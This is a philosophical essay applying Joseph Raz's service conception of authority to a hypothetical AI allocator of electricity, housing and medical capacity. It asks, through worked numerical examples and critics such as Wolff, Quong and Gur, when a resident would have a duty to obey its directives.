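# Raz's service conception of authority and a more reliable AI allocator

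## Practical authority and the case of an AI allocator

The service conception of authority is a theory about when one party can bind another by telling her what to do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it from the 1970s onward, mainly with law and the state in mind. He argues, roughly, that authorities earn their position by service, and that one party normally has authority over a person when she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself what to do. Because this test depends on results, which a machine might one day produce, it raises the question whether an AI system would have authority over people if it allocated scarce goods more reliably than they could, and whether they would have a duty to do as it directed.

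The question requires more precise terms because "authority" has several ordinary meanings, and a good argument for one kind of authority can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

### Authority, expertise and power

The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, uses a meteorologist and a police officer directing traffic to distinguish theoretical from practical authority. Theoretical authority, which some writers call epistemic authority, is expertise that gives others reason to believe something, as a meteorologist's forecast gives a driver reason to believe that it will rain. Practical authority is authority over what people do, and its holder exercises it by issuing directives and claiming that they are binding. When the officer raises a hand, the driver has reason to stop, whatever she believes about the traffic.

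One party can hold both theoretical and practical authority (Hershovitz mentions the Pope), but having theoretical authority does not amount to having practical authority. This is a difficulty for an AI system if the only reason to heed it is that it knows more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) reports that some philosophers find the idea of practical authority incoherent and treat political authorities as experts on what people's duties are. Raz did not share this view, and his theory is about practical authority.

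Authority differs from power. Robert Paul Wolff compares a robber's demand with a tax bill in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He hands his wallet to the robber because the alternative is worse, though he doesn't think the robber has a right to it. He normally pays the tax bill even when he thinks he could get away with not paying, because he takes the government to have a right to tax him. Authority also differs from influence. Hershovitz imagines getting someone to eat bean sprouts by blackmail, by a bribe or by describing their health benefits. Any of these might work, but none is an exercise of authority.

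A body has de facto authority if it claims authority and people largely obey it, whether or not that authority is legitimate. An AI system could acquire de facto authority simply because people fell into the habit of doing what it told them, but this would imply nothing about their duties.

### What an order claims to do

Raz explains binding directives by the reasons they give. A first-order reason is a reason to do something or refrain from it, as rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some other reason. Hershovitz gives the example of Aaron, who visits his grandmother in hospital only because he hopes to run into Michelle, on whom he has a crush. Aaron does what his grandmother's illness gives him reason to do, so in Raz's vocabulary he *conforms* to that reason. He does not *comply* with it, because he does not act *for* it.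 Since only a visit for her own sake would show her proper respect, he also had a second-order reason to comply. Raz thinks such cases are special, and that reasons generally call only for conformity, whatever the person's motive.

An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The commissioner of a baseball league may love the Milwaukee Brewers, but her office gives her a reason not to act on that affection in her official decisions. She may still think about the team, and may even make a ruling that helps it, as long as she does not rule that way because it is her team.

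Some reasons are also content-independent, meaning that their force does not come from the merits of the particular act. A parent can tell a child to go to the shop with his brother, or tell him not to, and either instruction gives the child a reason. But an instruction that would do the child great harm may give him no reason at all.

Hershovitz gives the example of a mother, Mary, who orders her son Patrick to wash the dishes when he might have mowed the lawn or played tennis. If she had made a request instead, she would have expected him to weigh it against his reasons for doing those other things, and to wash the dishes only if the reasons for doing so were stronger. By ordering him, she means to give him a new reason to wash the dishes and also a reason not to act on some of the reasons he already had. Raz calls the first a first-order reason, the second an exclusionary reason, and the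 combination a protected reason.

In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, the philosopher David Owens gives a harder example, in which an army officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The confiscation will inconvenience the motorist and sour relations with the townspeople. These are genuine reasons against it, but weighing them was the officer's job, and the soldier should not act on them. The exclusion has limits, though, and if the owner needs the car to stay alive, the soldier has to take that into account.

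A sceptic might say that an order is only a very weighty request. Raz's reply, as Hershovitz reports it, is that some requests are weighty and some orders exclude very little, so weight cannot be what distinguishes them. Owens worries that exclusion may not distinguish them either. Someone whose friend asks for help moving house may be obliged to turn up, and Owens suspects that every genuine request, binding or not, asks the hearer to set aside some contrary reasons. Expert advice can do the same. For Owens, the difference lies in how the obligation arises. To command is to communicate an intention to put someone under an obligation by that very communication. The friend, by contrast, gives a reason, which the friendship and the importance of the matter make binding. If he issued an instruction, he would cause puzzlement and dismay.

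Owens seems right about this, and the point is useful for thinking about machines. Even if people were obligated to follow a system's advice, that would not show that the system had commanded anything or had the standing to command.

This is only what an order *claims* to do. If the person who issues it lacks legitimate authority, the order may create no reasons at all.

### Wolff's problem

Wolff thought that hardly any order could justify its claim to be obeyed. He argues that people are responsible for their actions because they can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, and that each of them therefore has a continuing obligation to work out what she ought to do. A person who does this is autonomous in a sense Wolff takes from Kant, which means that she is subject only to laws she has made for herself. She can learn about her obligations from others, but only by seeing that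 their arguments are valid, as a mathematician learns from colleagues, and not by taking their word, as people do when an explorer describes what they cannot see. To obey is to do what someone says *because* he says it. An autonomous person may do what another tells her, but never for that reason, so she cannot acknowledge anyone's right to be obeyed. Wolff allows one exception, a direct democracy in which every citizen votes for every law, but he thinks the conditions for it are almost impossibly restrictive.

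This kind of anarchism allows for a good deal of compliance. Wolff imagines himself on a sinking ship while the captain gives orders about the lifeboats. He would probably do as the captain says, since confusion would harm everyone. But he would do the same if a passenger had begun shouting orders and the others were following them, so he denies that he is acknowledging the captain's authority.

One of the oldest arguments for authority that Wolff lists is Plato's, that people should submit to those with superior knowledge or wisdom. The case for obeying a superior AI derives from it. Wolff rejects the argument, but he concedes that it is reasonable to give up his autonomy in matters of health to his doctor. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. Yet a few paragraphs later he insists that American citizens have an obligation to master enough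 science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy. These positions are hard to reconcile, and Raz can be read as taking the concession seriously.

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), describes his subject as the possible justification of "subjecting one's will to that of another". In outline, he replies to Wolff that people exercise judgment in order to act on the right reasons, and that when following a directive is the better way to do so, a reasoning person can follow it without betraying her reason. Noam Gur, in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (2024), points out that Raz defends authority as compatible with autonomy, without disputing the moral standing Wolff gives it. Gur doubts that the tension between the two disappears even if Raz is correct, since on his analysis one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another.

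Raz was also arguing against a limited target, Wolff's claim that the very notion of justified authority is unsound. He agreed with more moderate sceptics that there is no general obligation to obey the law across its whole scope. If his argument against Wolff succeeds, it shows that justified authority is possible. Whether a particular government or machine has it must still be settled case by case.

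In Raz's usage, a legitimate authority is one whose directives its subjects have a duty to obey. Other writers require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which legitimacy is only a liberty to rule, meaning that the state is justified in issuing and enforcing its directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to comply. On another view, people must not interfere with a legitimate authority, just as foreign powers must not interfere with a legitimate state, but they need not obey it. Outside political philosophy, theorists often call a regime legitimate when its citizens by and large accept it. So a person who calls an AI system's decisions legitimate may mean that people accept them, that the system is justified in making them, or, in Raz's sense, that people have a duty to obey them.

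### The allocator

Suppose machines do nearly all the work in an economy. In one city an AI system, the allocator, distributes electricity, housing and medical capacity more reliably than the people it serves could. Because machines do the work, the allocator seldom tells anyone to work. When it asks anything of people, it mostly asks them to use less, wait or move out. Ruth, a resident of the city, lives alone in a large flat, owns an electric car and is waiting for a knee operation.

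The case assumes that the allocator can issue directives. Kenneth Himma argues in *The Nature of Authority* (2024) that only personal and rational beings issue what he calls authoritative tellings, which tell people what to do and create obligations to comply. He would therefore dispute the assumption for any system that is not such a being. With that objection set aside for now, the allocator may do four kinds of thing.

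| | Electricity | Housing | Medical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advise** | Informs Ruth that charging her car after midnight strains the grid least | Informs her that a smaller flat near her sister is free | Informs her that a clinic across the city has a shorter wait |
| **Deliver goods** | Sends power to her building | Has machines repair her roof | Sends a machine to treat her knee at home |
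| **Change entitlements** | Lowers her monthly quota | Assigns her flat to a family of five | Gives her place on the surgical list to someone in greater need |
| **Direct** | Orders her to draw less than one kilowatt between six and nine in the evening | Orders her to vacate the flat by the end of the month | Orders her to give up a hospital bed by noon |

Advice gives Ruth reason to believe something, and given how good the allocator is, she would be foolish to ignore it, but she would not be disobeying it. She may even be obliged to take the advice, for instance because she promised an insurer that she would follow medical recommendations, a possibility Owens raises about doctors. Her obligation would then come from her promise, not from a command by the allocator.

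The allocator does not require the recipient to do anything when it delivers electricity, so delivery is not an exercise of authority. Human governments also do much that is not an exercise of authority. Raz's examples, as Hershovitz summarizes them, are owning property, taking part in markets and employing people. Raz thought that such conduct still needs a justification, and the allocator's would too. If it sends electricity to the wrong district, people can complain of waste or unfairness, but their complaint does not concern a duty to obey.

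The same is true of much that looks like control. If the allocator throttles the supply at Ruth's meter, her consumption falls, but she hasn't obeyed anyone. The allocator may be justified in throttling it, and Ruth may have a duty not to tamper with the meter, but she could have that duty without having any duty to obey. A system that runs the electricity supply and the clinics could do a great deal this way without issuing any directives.

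Changes of entitlement are harder to classify. A new entry in the housing register that gives the flat to the family of five does not yet require Ruth to do anything. But a right to a flat is worth little unless other people have duties to keep out of it. Once the allocator tells Ruth and her neighbours that the flat is now the family's and that they must respect this, it claims to have put them under those duties, and the question arises whether they have a duty to obey. Owens classes a judge's verdict as a command on similar grounds, because it imposes obligations by declaration.

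The allocator's order to draw less than one kilowatt claims to bind Ruth despite whatever reasons she has for running the oven at seven. She may keep to the limit for reasons of her own. Perhaps her neighbours are keeping to it and the grid will fail unless she does too. She would then be in Wolff's position on the ship, and could cooperate without granting the allocator any authority. For the allocator to have authority in Raz's sense, she must have a duty to keep to the limit because the allocator has set it, even on an evening when she is fairly sure that one more oven would do no harm.

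## The normal justification thesis: what the allocator would have to show

Raz explains how Ruth could come to have such a duty with what he calls the normal justification thesis. He stated it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in a passage that Hershovitz quotes. The normal way to establish that one person has authority over another is to show that the second is "likely better to comply with the reasons which apply to him" if he accepts the first person's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow those reasons directly. The reasons do not include the directives themselves. If they did, the test would be far too easy to pass, since people who try to follow directives usually do better at following them.

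Ruth has reasons that bear on how much electricity she uses before the allocator tells her anything. She wants to cook dinner and charge her car, and she ought not to leave her neighbours without power. To establish the allocator's authority over her in the normal way, someone would have to show that she would probably act better on these reasons, taken together, by keeping to its limits than by deciding for herself each evening how much to draw. She need not have agreed to the arrangement. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that Raz takes reasons to be facts that generally hold whatever a person believes about them. Whether the allocator passes this test is therefore also a matter of fact, although Raz requires that people be able to know it.

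### Conforming without complying

Hershovitz corrects the 1986 wording by replacing "comply" with "conform". If Ruth keeps to her limit because the allocator ordered her to, and not for her neighbours' sake, she conforms to a reason without complying with it, like Aaron at the hospital.

Raz restated the thesis in 2006 in *The Problem of Authority*. As Kirby sets it out, that version requires that a person conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway if she intends to be guided by the directives than if she does not. The allocator therefore has to bring Ruth's conduct closer to what consideration for her neighbours, and her other reasons, require, but it doesn't have to make her more considerate.

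Kirby notes that people can also conform to reason because they fear punishment or because someone has manipulated them. A throttle on Ruth's meter might keep her consumption closer to the right level than any order could, but it would not meet the thesis, which concerns someone who *intends* to be guided. Kirby takes Raz to mean that authority helps people judge how to act, so that they conform better to reason through their own judgment.

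The same wording creates a practical difficulty for the allocator. The test is how well Ruth would do if she tried to follow the allocator's orders, which may be worse than if she followed them perfectly. If the limits change every ten minutes, or reach her after she has put the dinner in the oven, she might do better to ignore them even though they are all correct.

The 2006 version also describes the alternative to following directives more loosely. In 1986 Raz took it to be trying to follow one's reasons directly, but he now takes it to be whatever the person would do if she did not intend to be guided by the directives. Ruth might estimate her share from scratch, but she might also ask a neighbour, adopt a rule of thumb or treat the allocator's figures as advice. The allocator therefore has to do better than the method she would actually use, even if it already does better than she would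 by guessing.

### Reasons that already apply to Ruth

According to the dependence thesis, which Raz also stated in 1986, authorities should base all their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct and that bear on what those people should do in the circumstances. Raz calls these dependent reasons. Authorities can fail to meet this standard.

Dependent reasons can come from other people's interests. Kirby explains that Raz derives all reasons from what is valuable, and derives duties to other people from the reason to promote and protect their interests. A neighbour's need for heating can therefore be a reason that applies to Ruth. Hershovitz notes that dependent reasons can also come from other authorities. If the city council has ruled that people on home dialysis come first, the allocator can rely on that ruling when it sets Ruth's limit.

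But the reasons have to be Ruth's, and a reason for the city is not always a reason for her. Suppose the allocator correctly calculates that total welfare would rise if the family of five had her flat. This gives the city a reason to look for a way of housing them there. People who accept the calculation can still disagree about whether it gives Ruth a reason to leave her home by the end of the month, because that is a moral question. A strict utilitarian, who thinks everyone should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall, would say it does. Someone who thinks people may give extra weight to their own homes and projects might say it gives her only a weak reason, or none. An allocator could therefore be very reliable at raising welfare across the city and still be a poor guide to what Ruth has reason to do. Overlooking this seems to be the easiest mistake to make in arguing from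 a machine's performance to its authority, because designers would naturally measure the performance of the whole system.

Under the dependence thesis, authorities only work with reasons people already have. Hershovitz, citing Raz, says it doesn't follow that authorities can never change what anyone ought to do. Before the allocator sets any limits, Ruth may have reason to help prevent a blackout but no reason to draw exactly 35 units. Once everyone on her street is using the same set of limits, she may have a reason to draw no more than 35.

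Kirby takes the dependence thesis to require that a command come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the subject's reasons. Hershovitz says that the normal justification thesis tests only the content of directives, and that how an authority arrived at them is at most evidence of how good they are. An allocator could set limits by finding patterns in past evenings and predicting which limits people would later agree had been right, and it might never weigh Ruth's reasons. It could pass the test as Hershovitz describes it, but it would seem to violate the dependence thesis as Kirby describes it. Raz's own wording, that directives should be "based on" dependent reasons, favours Kirby. Still, if the requirement is meant to help people conform to their reasons, it isn't obvious why a system that does this another way should fail.

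### One person and one matter at a time

Hershovitz illustrates the thesis with two patients. Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine. He is more likely to take the best medicine if he follows the orders of Eboo, a doctor, so Eboo has authority over him about which medicine to take. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor. His mother, who has no medical training, likes to dispense folk remedies. Dave would do better by relying on his own judgment, so she has no such authority over him.

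However, Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave knows slightly more about the illness. Dave is emotionally involved because the illness is his own, and Eboo may judge it with less bias. Ruth is in a similar position whenever she estimates her fair share of something scarce. She may know more about her needs than the allocator does but still overestimate them.

Hershovitz concludes that the justification of authority is personal, because the same party may have authority over one person and not over another. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Leila is an electrical engineer who has studied the street's supply for years and estimates her own fair share more accurately than the allocator does. On accuracy alone, the allocator's limits could bind Ruth and not Leila. Raz accepts this kind of result for governments, saying in *The Morality of Freedom* that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject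 to the government's authority over drug safety, even if most other people are. Governments usually claim the same authority over everyone, and he thinks they often claim more than they have.

Authority also varies from one matter to another. The allocator's record with electricity does not show that it should decide who lives in Ruth's flat. Electricity use is easy to measure, but the value of living near a sister, or of staying in a home after thirty years, is harder to record and may be missing from the allocator's data.

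An average across a whole city can hide both kinds of variation. The allocator might do better than most residents but much worse than those who use unusual medical equipment at home, because it has misjudged their needs. The fact that other residents did better by deferring would not give these people a reason to defer.

It is hard to say how finely to divide matters. If each directive were a separate matter, the allocator would have authority only when its particular limit was better than Ruth's own, and she would have to work out the right answer every time to know whether she had to obey. If all electricity use were a single matter, she might have to follow the allocator even on evenings when she is plainly the better judge, such as when she has a fever that it has no record of. A sensible division would probably follow differences that she can recognise without redoing the allocator's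 calculations. The allocator will still sometimes make mistakes within such a category, but one bad limit would not show that it lacks authority there, because the thesis concerns how she is *likely* to do.

### What passing would settle

Raz called this the *normal* way of justifying authority, and he meant "normal" as a qualification. According to McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011), Raz stressed in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010) that meeting the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for authority. Critics often treat it as sufficient anyway, as Stephen Darwall does.

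Meeting the normal justification thesis is not sufficient for authority because Raz imposes other requirements. These include the independence condition, under which acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. McBride also reports that Raz does not think an expert's opinion can meet the thesis by itself. If that is right, Hershovitz's doctors are doubtful examples, and a more accurate allocator would need something besides its accuracy to meet the thesis.

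Raz thinks the test is not necessary because consent and respect can also help justify an authority. Kirby describes these as subsidiary arguments with a very limited role. Neither can generally justify an authority that has no other justification, but the value of the loyalty or community they express may be enough to justify one that falls just short. Hershovitz agrees with Raz that consent cannot usually make an illegitimate political authority legitimate, and he compares consenting to a wicked authority with promising to do something atrocious. So if the people of Ruth's city had voted for the allocator, their vote might justify its authority if it did only very slightly worse than they would have done, but not if its limits regularly left the sick without heating.

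### Three households and 100 units

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which reasons people have. One evening Ruth wants 50 units of electricity and her neighbours Daniel and Leila want 40 each, 130 in all, but only 100 are available. The allocator orders Ruth to draw no more than 35 units and the others no more than 32.5 each. Over many such evenings, Ruth's estimates of her fair share are off by 12 units on average, and the allocator's are off by 3.

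On these figures the allocator is four times as accurate as Ruth, but whether she would do better to obey it depends on what she has reason to do.

**If only Ruth's self-interest counts**, the order serves her badly. Suppose she can draw as much as she likes, and the only effect of drawing more is to leave less for the others. If she takes the 50 units she wants, Daniel and Leila get 25 each, and she has a better evening than she would with 35. A more accurate allocator wouldn't change this, because it estimates her fair share and she wants as much as she can use.

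Ruth might have a selfish reason to cooperate if the others would otherwise retaliate. But suppose all three try to take everything they want, and the wires divide the supply in proportion to demand. Ruth would get 50/130 of the 100 units, or about 38.5, which is still more than the allocator allows her. To show that obedience was in her interest, one would have to identify some further harm from competing this way, such as damaged equipment or bad relations with her neighbours.

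**If Ruth has a duty to take no more than her share**, the order serves her well. She has a reason to find the correct figure, and she misses it by 12 units on average, while the allocator misses by 3. If both err too high as often as too low, and by similar amounts, her excess averages 6 units an evening and the excess under the allocator's limits averages 1.5, counting evenings without excess as zero. If she always errs in her own favour, as people tend to, her average excess is 12.

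Ruth could avoid taking too much by drawing only 10 units every night, but then she would often have to go without a hot meal for no good reason. The thesis covers all her reasons, including her reason to use what is hers and her duty not to use more, so errors in both directions count against her own judgment. The allocator must also be compared with what she would actually do without it. If she and her neighbours would otherwise agree to take a third each, and this came within 2 units of the correct figure on average, the allocator's accuracy would give her no reason to prefer its limits.

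Leila, by contrast, does not need the allocator to work out her share if her own estimates miss by only 2 units. She may still need it for other reasons, such as coordinating with her neighbours.

### Quong's restriction to duties

The contrast between these two cases raises the question of which reasons should count in the test. Raz does not exclude a reason just because it is prudential. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong proposes a narrower version in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). On his version, one way to show that someone has legitimate authority is to show that the subject would probably fulfil her duties of justice better by accepting that person's directives as binding than by trying to fulfil those duties directly.

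On this version, the allocator's limit could bind Ruth if she owed it to her neighbours not to take more than her share and the limit helped her meet that duty. It could not bind her merely because it was good for her. This version has the advantage of explaining where the duty to obey comes from, since Ruth already had a duty and the allocator helps her identify what it requires. If she had only a reason to save money, ignoring a money-saving order might be foolish, but it would be harder to see why it was *wrong*.

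Quong's larger political reason for the restriction is that he objects to perfectionism, the view that governments may act on judgments about which ways of living are good. Billingham's *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* identifies three main objections in Quong's book, that perfectionism is manipulative, paternalistic and illegitimate, and argues that some forms of perfectionism can escape all three. Raz is a perfectionist. If an allocator gave Ruth extra electricity for practising the piano and less for watching television because music would make her life better, it could in principle be relying on the kind of reason that counts on Raz's version, but that reason would do nothing to establish its authority on Quong's.

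The restriction has drawbacks. Andy probably has no duty of justice to take the best medicine for himself, so Eboo's skill would give Eboo no authority over him. Some readers will welcome this result, since disobeying one's doctor more often seems unwise than wrong. But the restriction may also exclude duties that matter for allocation and are not clearly duties of justice, such as a duty to help a stranger when doing so requires little sacrifice.

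Quong's version also requires a view about what justice demands. If Ruth has a duty of justice to give up spare rooms to people who need them, the allocator might help her fulfil it by telling her when to move and who should get the flat. But its skill at matching families to flats does not give her that duty if she lacks it. The restriction makes authority easier to connect with duty, but it does not settle the hardest question about Ruth's flat, which is whether she has a duty to give it up.

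### When the need is only to avoid a blackout

Now suppose that drawing more than 100 units in total cuts off all three households, rather than just leaving less for someone else, and that none of them has any other reason to prefer one division to another. Any division that adds up to no more than 100 will keep the power on if everyone follows it. The allocator's division of 35, 32.5 and 32.5 would work, but so would 50, 25 and 25, or an old table of limits posted in the hall.

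The allocator's accuracy about fair shares matters little in this case, and pursuing it could even be harmful. If the three households' correct shares add up to 100 and the allocator estimates each share separately, it might set every limit 3 units too high. Each estimate would be close, but the total would be 109 and the power would fail. Fixed limits that ignored fairness would have kept the power on.

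This is close to what Raz calls a coordination problem. In the definition Hershovitz quotes, the vast majority have sufficient reason to prefer whatever action the vast majority are likely to take. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on, where it hardly matters which side people choose as long as they choose the same one. Hershovitz explains that a body able to enforce a solution may have legitimate authority over such a matter without any expertise or better judgment, because its directives let people conform to reasons they could not satisfy as well on their own.

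The allocator's solution is useless, however, if the others don't follow it. If Daniel and Leila ignore the allocator and draw 40 units each while Ruth obeys it, the total reaches 115 and all three lose power. Ruth would have to draw no more than 20 to prevent this, whatever the allocator had ordered. Whether its order binds her therefore depends partly on what her neighbours are likely to do.

Raz generalizes from cases of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom*. He argues that there is a strong case that no political authority can be legitimate unless it also has de facto authority, since the justification of political authority always rests largely on its ability to solve coordination problems. On this view, an excellent allocator running unnoticed on a university computer would have no authority over the grid in Ruth's city. Even if a newer system had an average error of 1 unit and the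 existing one had an error of 3, Ruth could not prevent blackouts by switching to it on her own.

People have to obey the allocator before they have a duty to obey it, which may seem circular, but they could begin obeying for other reasons, such as habit or fear of penalties. A more troubling problem is that the system people happen to follow gains an advantage over its rivals that has nothing to do with its merits. Raz can reply that obedience alone is not enough, and that people usually have other reasons besides avoiding a blackout. Fairness is one of them, and it makes the allocator's accuracy matter too. If the allocator gave Ruth 5 units every night and her neighbours 47.5 each, the lights would stay on, but the division would fit badly with the neighbours' duty not to take more than their share.

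Fairness may also be needed to explain Ruth's reasons in a large city. When three households share a strict limit of 100, one household's excess can cause a blackout for everyone, but among a million households, one more oven will almost never cause one. Ruth's wish to avoid a blackout then gives her hardly any reason to keep to her limit on a particular evening, so any case for keeping to it has to rest mainly on a duty to share a burden that others are bearing.

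### When no division is uniquely right

The allocator can miss by 3 units only if there is a correct figure. Several simple rules for dividing the 100 units seem fair, but they give different results. Under the equal-cuts rule in the table, each household gets 10 units fewer than it wanted.

| Rule | Ruth | Daniel | Leila | Error in the allocator's limit of 35 for Ruth | Error if Ruth chose 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
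| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Shares in proportion to demand | 38.5 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal cuts | 40 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 0 |

If Ruth chose 40, she would be exactly right under equal cuts and the allocator would be 5 units out, but under equal shares the allocator would be much closer than she would. Whoever measured their average errors over many evenings must have chosen a standard first, and a different standard could have reversed the result.

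If one of these rules is correct, "more reliable" has a clear meaning even when people disagree about the standard, although it may be hard to establish which party is more reliable. But sometimes there may be no correct answer. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. Suppose that five units would let Ruth cook for her sister or let Leila's band rehearse, and that neither use seems better. If the two uses were equal in value, a slightly better dinner would make Ruth's use the better one. If it doesn't, they were not equal, and no precise measurement would have shown which to prefer.

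Where the options are incommensurable, none is best, so the allocator cannot be more reliable at finding the best one. It could still be more reliable at avoiding bad ones. Giving Ruth 90 units and her neighbours 5 each would be unfair by any plausible standard. If she often chose figures that no reasonable rule could support and the allocator rarely did, she could gain by following it. But if every figure from 33.3 to 40 is acceptable for her, 35 is no more accurate than 38, and an average error of 3 units has no clear meaning within that range.

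The three households would still need a definite figure. Each might have a duty not to take more than a fair share, but if that duty allowed a range of amounts, each could choose an acceptable figure and the total could still exceed 100 units. McBride reports that Raz's standard cases of meeting the test include making indeterminate boundaries definite and solving coordination problems. The allocator could do both by choosing one acceptable division and getting everyone to follow it, though a lottery among the acceptable divisions would work just as well if people followed the result.

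## Why a binding directive replaces a person's own judgment

Suppose the allocator has passed Raz's test and orders Ruth to leave her oven off this evening. She thinks the order is a mistake. According to Raz's preemption thesis, the fact that a legitimate authority requires an action is a reason to do it, and this reason "should exclude and take the place of some of" the person's other reasons. On this view, Ruth should not simply weigh the order against her hunger and her own estimate of how much power the street can spare.

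Under the thesis, an order replaces only some of a person's reasons. Rocchè (2026) explains in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making* that an order excludes only reasons on which the authority has the power to rule. If the allocator's power covers ordinary uses of electricity, its order replaces Ruth's wish for a hot dinner and her neighbours' need for heating, but it might leave in place a reason of another kind, such as a danger to someone's life. Like the baseball commissioner, Ruth may still think about the excluded reasons, as long as she doesn't act on them.

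### Counting the same reason twice

One of Raz's arguments for the pre-emption thesis concerns double counting. Under the dependence thesis, a good directive sums up reasons that its subjects already have. Suppose the allocator orders Ruth to leave the oven off because her neighbours need the power. If she weighs their need against her dinner, and then counts the order as a further reason to leave the oven off, she has counted their need twice. Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* that she may count the directive or the reasons behind it, but not both.

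This seems right, but it doesn't show that she should keep the order. She could count her neighbours' need and ignore the order, or she could treat the order as evidence. If the allocator has information that Ruth lacks, such as a report of a failed substation, she can infer from its order that the need is greater than she thought and revise her estimate without counting anything twice. Raz needs an argument about reliability to show that she should keep the order and drop her own weighing.

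### What second-guessing costs

Raz warns that if people could challenge a directive every time it was mistaken, they would lose the advantage of accepting a more reliable guide. Ruth would have to use her own judgment to decide which orders were mistaken, and her judgment is wrong more often than the allocator's.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the loss. The question each evening is whether Ruth can run her oven at seven without taking more than her share. She answers correctly on 70 evenings out of 100, and the allocator on 90. Their errors are independent, so when one is wrong, the other is no more or less likely to be wrong that evening.

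They are then both right on 63 evenings (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right. The allocator is right on 27 of these, or 79% of the time, and Ruth on 7. If Ruth always follows the allocator, she does the right thing on 63 + 27 = 90 evenings. If she overrides it in a random half of their disagreements, she does the right thing on 63 + 13.5 + 3.5 = 80.

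Raz also considers a subtler compromise, in which someone who knows that an authority is better than she is treats the reasons on its side as, say, 20% stronger than they seem to her. He replies that when this brings her round to the authority's view, her error rate falls to the authority's, but when she still contradicts it, her error rate stays where it was. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) quotes this passage in order to criticise it. If her errors and the authority's are independent, Raz understates how often she is wrong when she contradicts it. Ruth is normally wrong on 30% of evenings, but on 79% of the evenings when she contradicts the allocator.

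Raz assumes, however, that she has no other relevant information. Her 70% is an average, and she may do much better on some evenings than on others. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on one evening in five, perhaps because a neighbour has told her he will be away, and she knows which evenings these are. The allocator is still right 90% of the time on those evenings. If she relies on her own judgment then and follows the allocator otherwise, she does the right thing on 19 + 72 = 91 evenings out of 100. But if she has overestimated herself, and her rate on those evenings is actually 85%, the total is 17 + 72 = 89.

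| What Ruth does | Evenings out of 100 on which she does the right thing |
|---|---|
| Always relies on her own judgment | 70 |
| Overrides the allocator in a random half of disagreements | 80 |
| Always follows the allocator | 90 |
| Relies on herself on one evening in five, when she is right 95% of the time | 91 |
| Does the same, but is really right only 85% of the time on those evenings | 89 |

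On the evenings Ruth picks to use her own judgment, she has to be right more than 90% of the time to beat the allocator, however much better than usual she is. She also has to pick the right evenings. If she is right 70% of the time on average and 95% of the time on a fifth of evenings, she is right only about 64% of the time on the rest. If she picks a fifth of evenings and follows the allocator on the others, but half her picks are ordinary evenings, her total accuracy falls to about 88%.

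### Clear mistakes and the limits of jurisdiction

Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from significant ones, and he allows that people might disobey a directive when its mistake is so clear that they can recognise it without deliberating. An order to draw 500 units from a supply of 100 is clearly wrong, and Ruth can see this without working out anyone's share. A limit set 15 units too low because of a faulty sensor may do her more harm, but she would have to redo the allocator's calculations to discover it. Raz argues that significant mistakes do not as such put a directive outside an authority's power, because people would need the authority's own expertise to identify them.

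This exception fits the arithmetic. Suppose that on 2 of the 7 evenings when Ruth is right and the allocator is wrong, its mistake is obvious at a glance. If she disobeys only then, she does the right thing on 92 evenings. In the remaining 32 disagreements, the allocator is right 27 times, or 84% of the time, so she has even less reason to second-guess it then.

Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, argues that exceptions of this kind cannot save the preemption thesis. Even a competent authority will sometimes direct people to do something morally wrong, and a good general rule can do so in unusual circumstances. Some of these wrongs will be so grave and obvious that a moral agent should refuse, but nobody can describe all such cases in advance. A defender of Raz can reply that these cases fall outside the authority's jurisdiction, or that its orders do not exclude the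 reasons that matter in them. But Gur argues that people can tell whether one of these broad exceptions applies only by weighing the reasons for and against obeying, and that an exclusionary reason cannot coherently depend on that weighing.

Suppose Ruth's sister comes to stay and brings an oxygen concentrator. The allocator has no record of it, and running it would put Ruth over her limit. The allocator's designers could write an exception for medical equipment, but next month the problem might be a freezing infant or a burst pipe, which that exception wouldn't cover. If they instead write an exception for any order that would cause serious harm, Ruth has to weigh the merits herself, by judging how serious the harm is and comparing it with what her neighbours would suffer.

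Under Raz's 2006 version of the limit, an authority is legitimate over a domain only if there is no part of the domain where people can know the authority fails the test. Quigley argues that "can know" is ambiguous. If it means people can see the failure at once, it adds little to the exception for clear mistakes. If it means they could discover the failure by investigating, then Ruth may investigate any order that is important enough, and orders will exclude her own reasons only when little is at stake.

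Raz could perhaps take an intermediate position, on which people work out beforehand which *kinds* of case an authority covers. If Ruth learns that the allocator never receives information about visitors, she can conclude that it has no authority where a visitor's needs are decisive. She could then plug in the oxygen concentrator without first comparing her sister's need with everyone else's, but she would still have to leave the oven off when she was merely hungry. This position would handle many cases but not all, and Gur's argument requires only that some remain.

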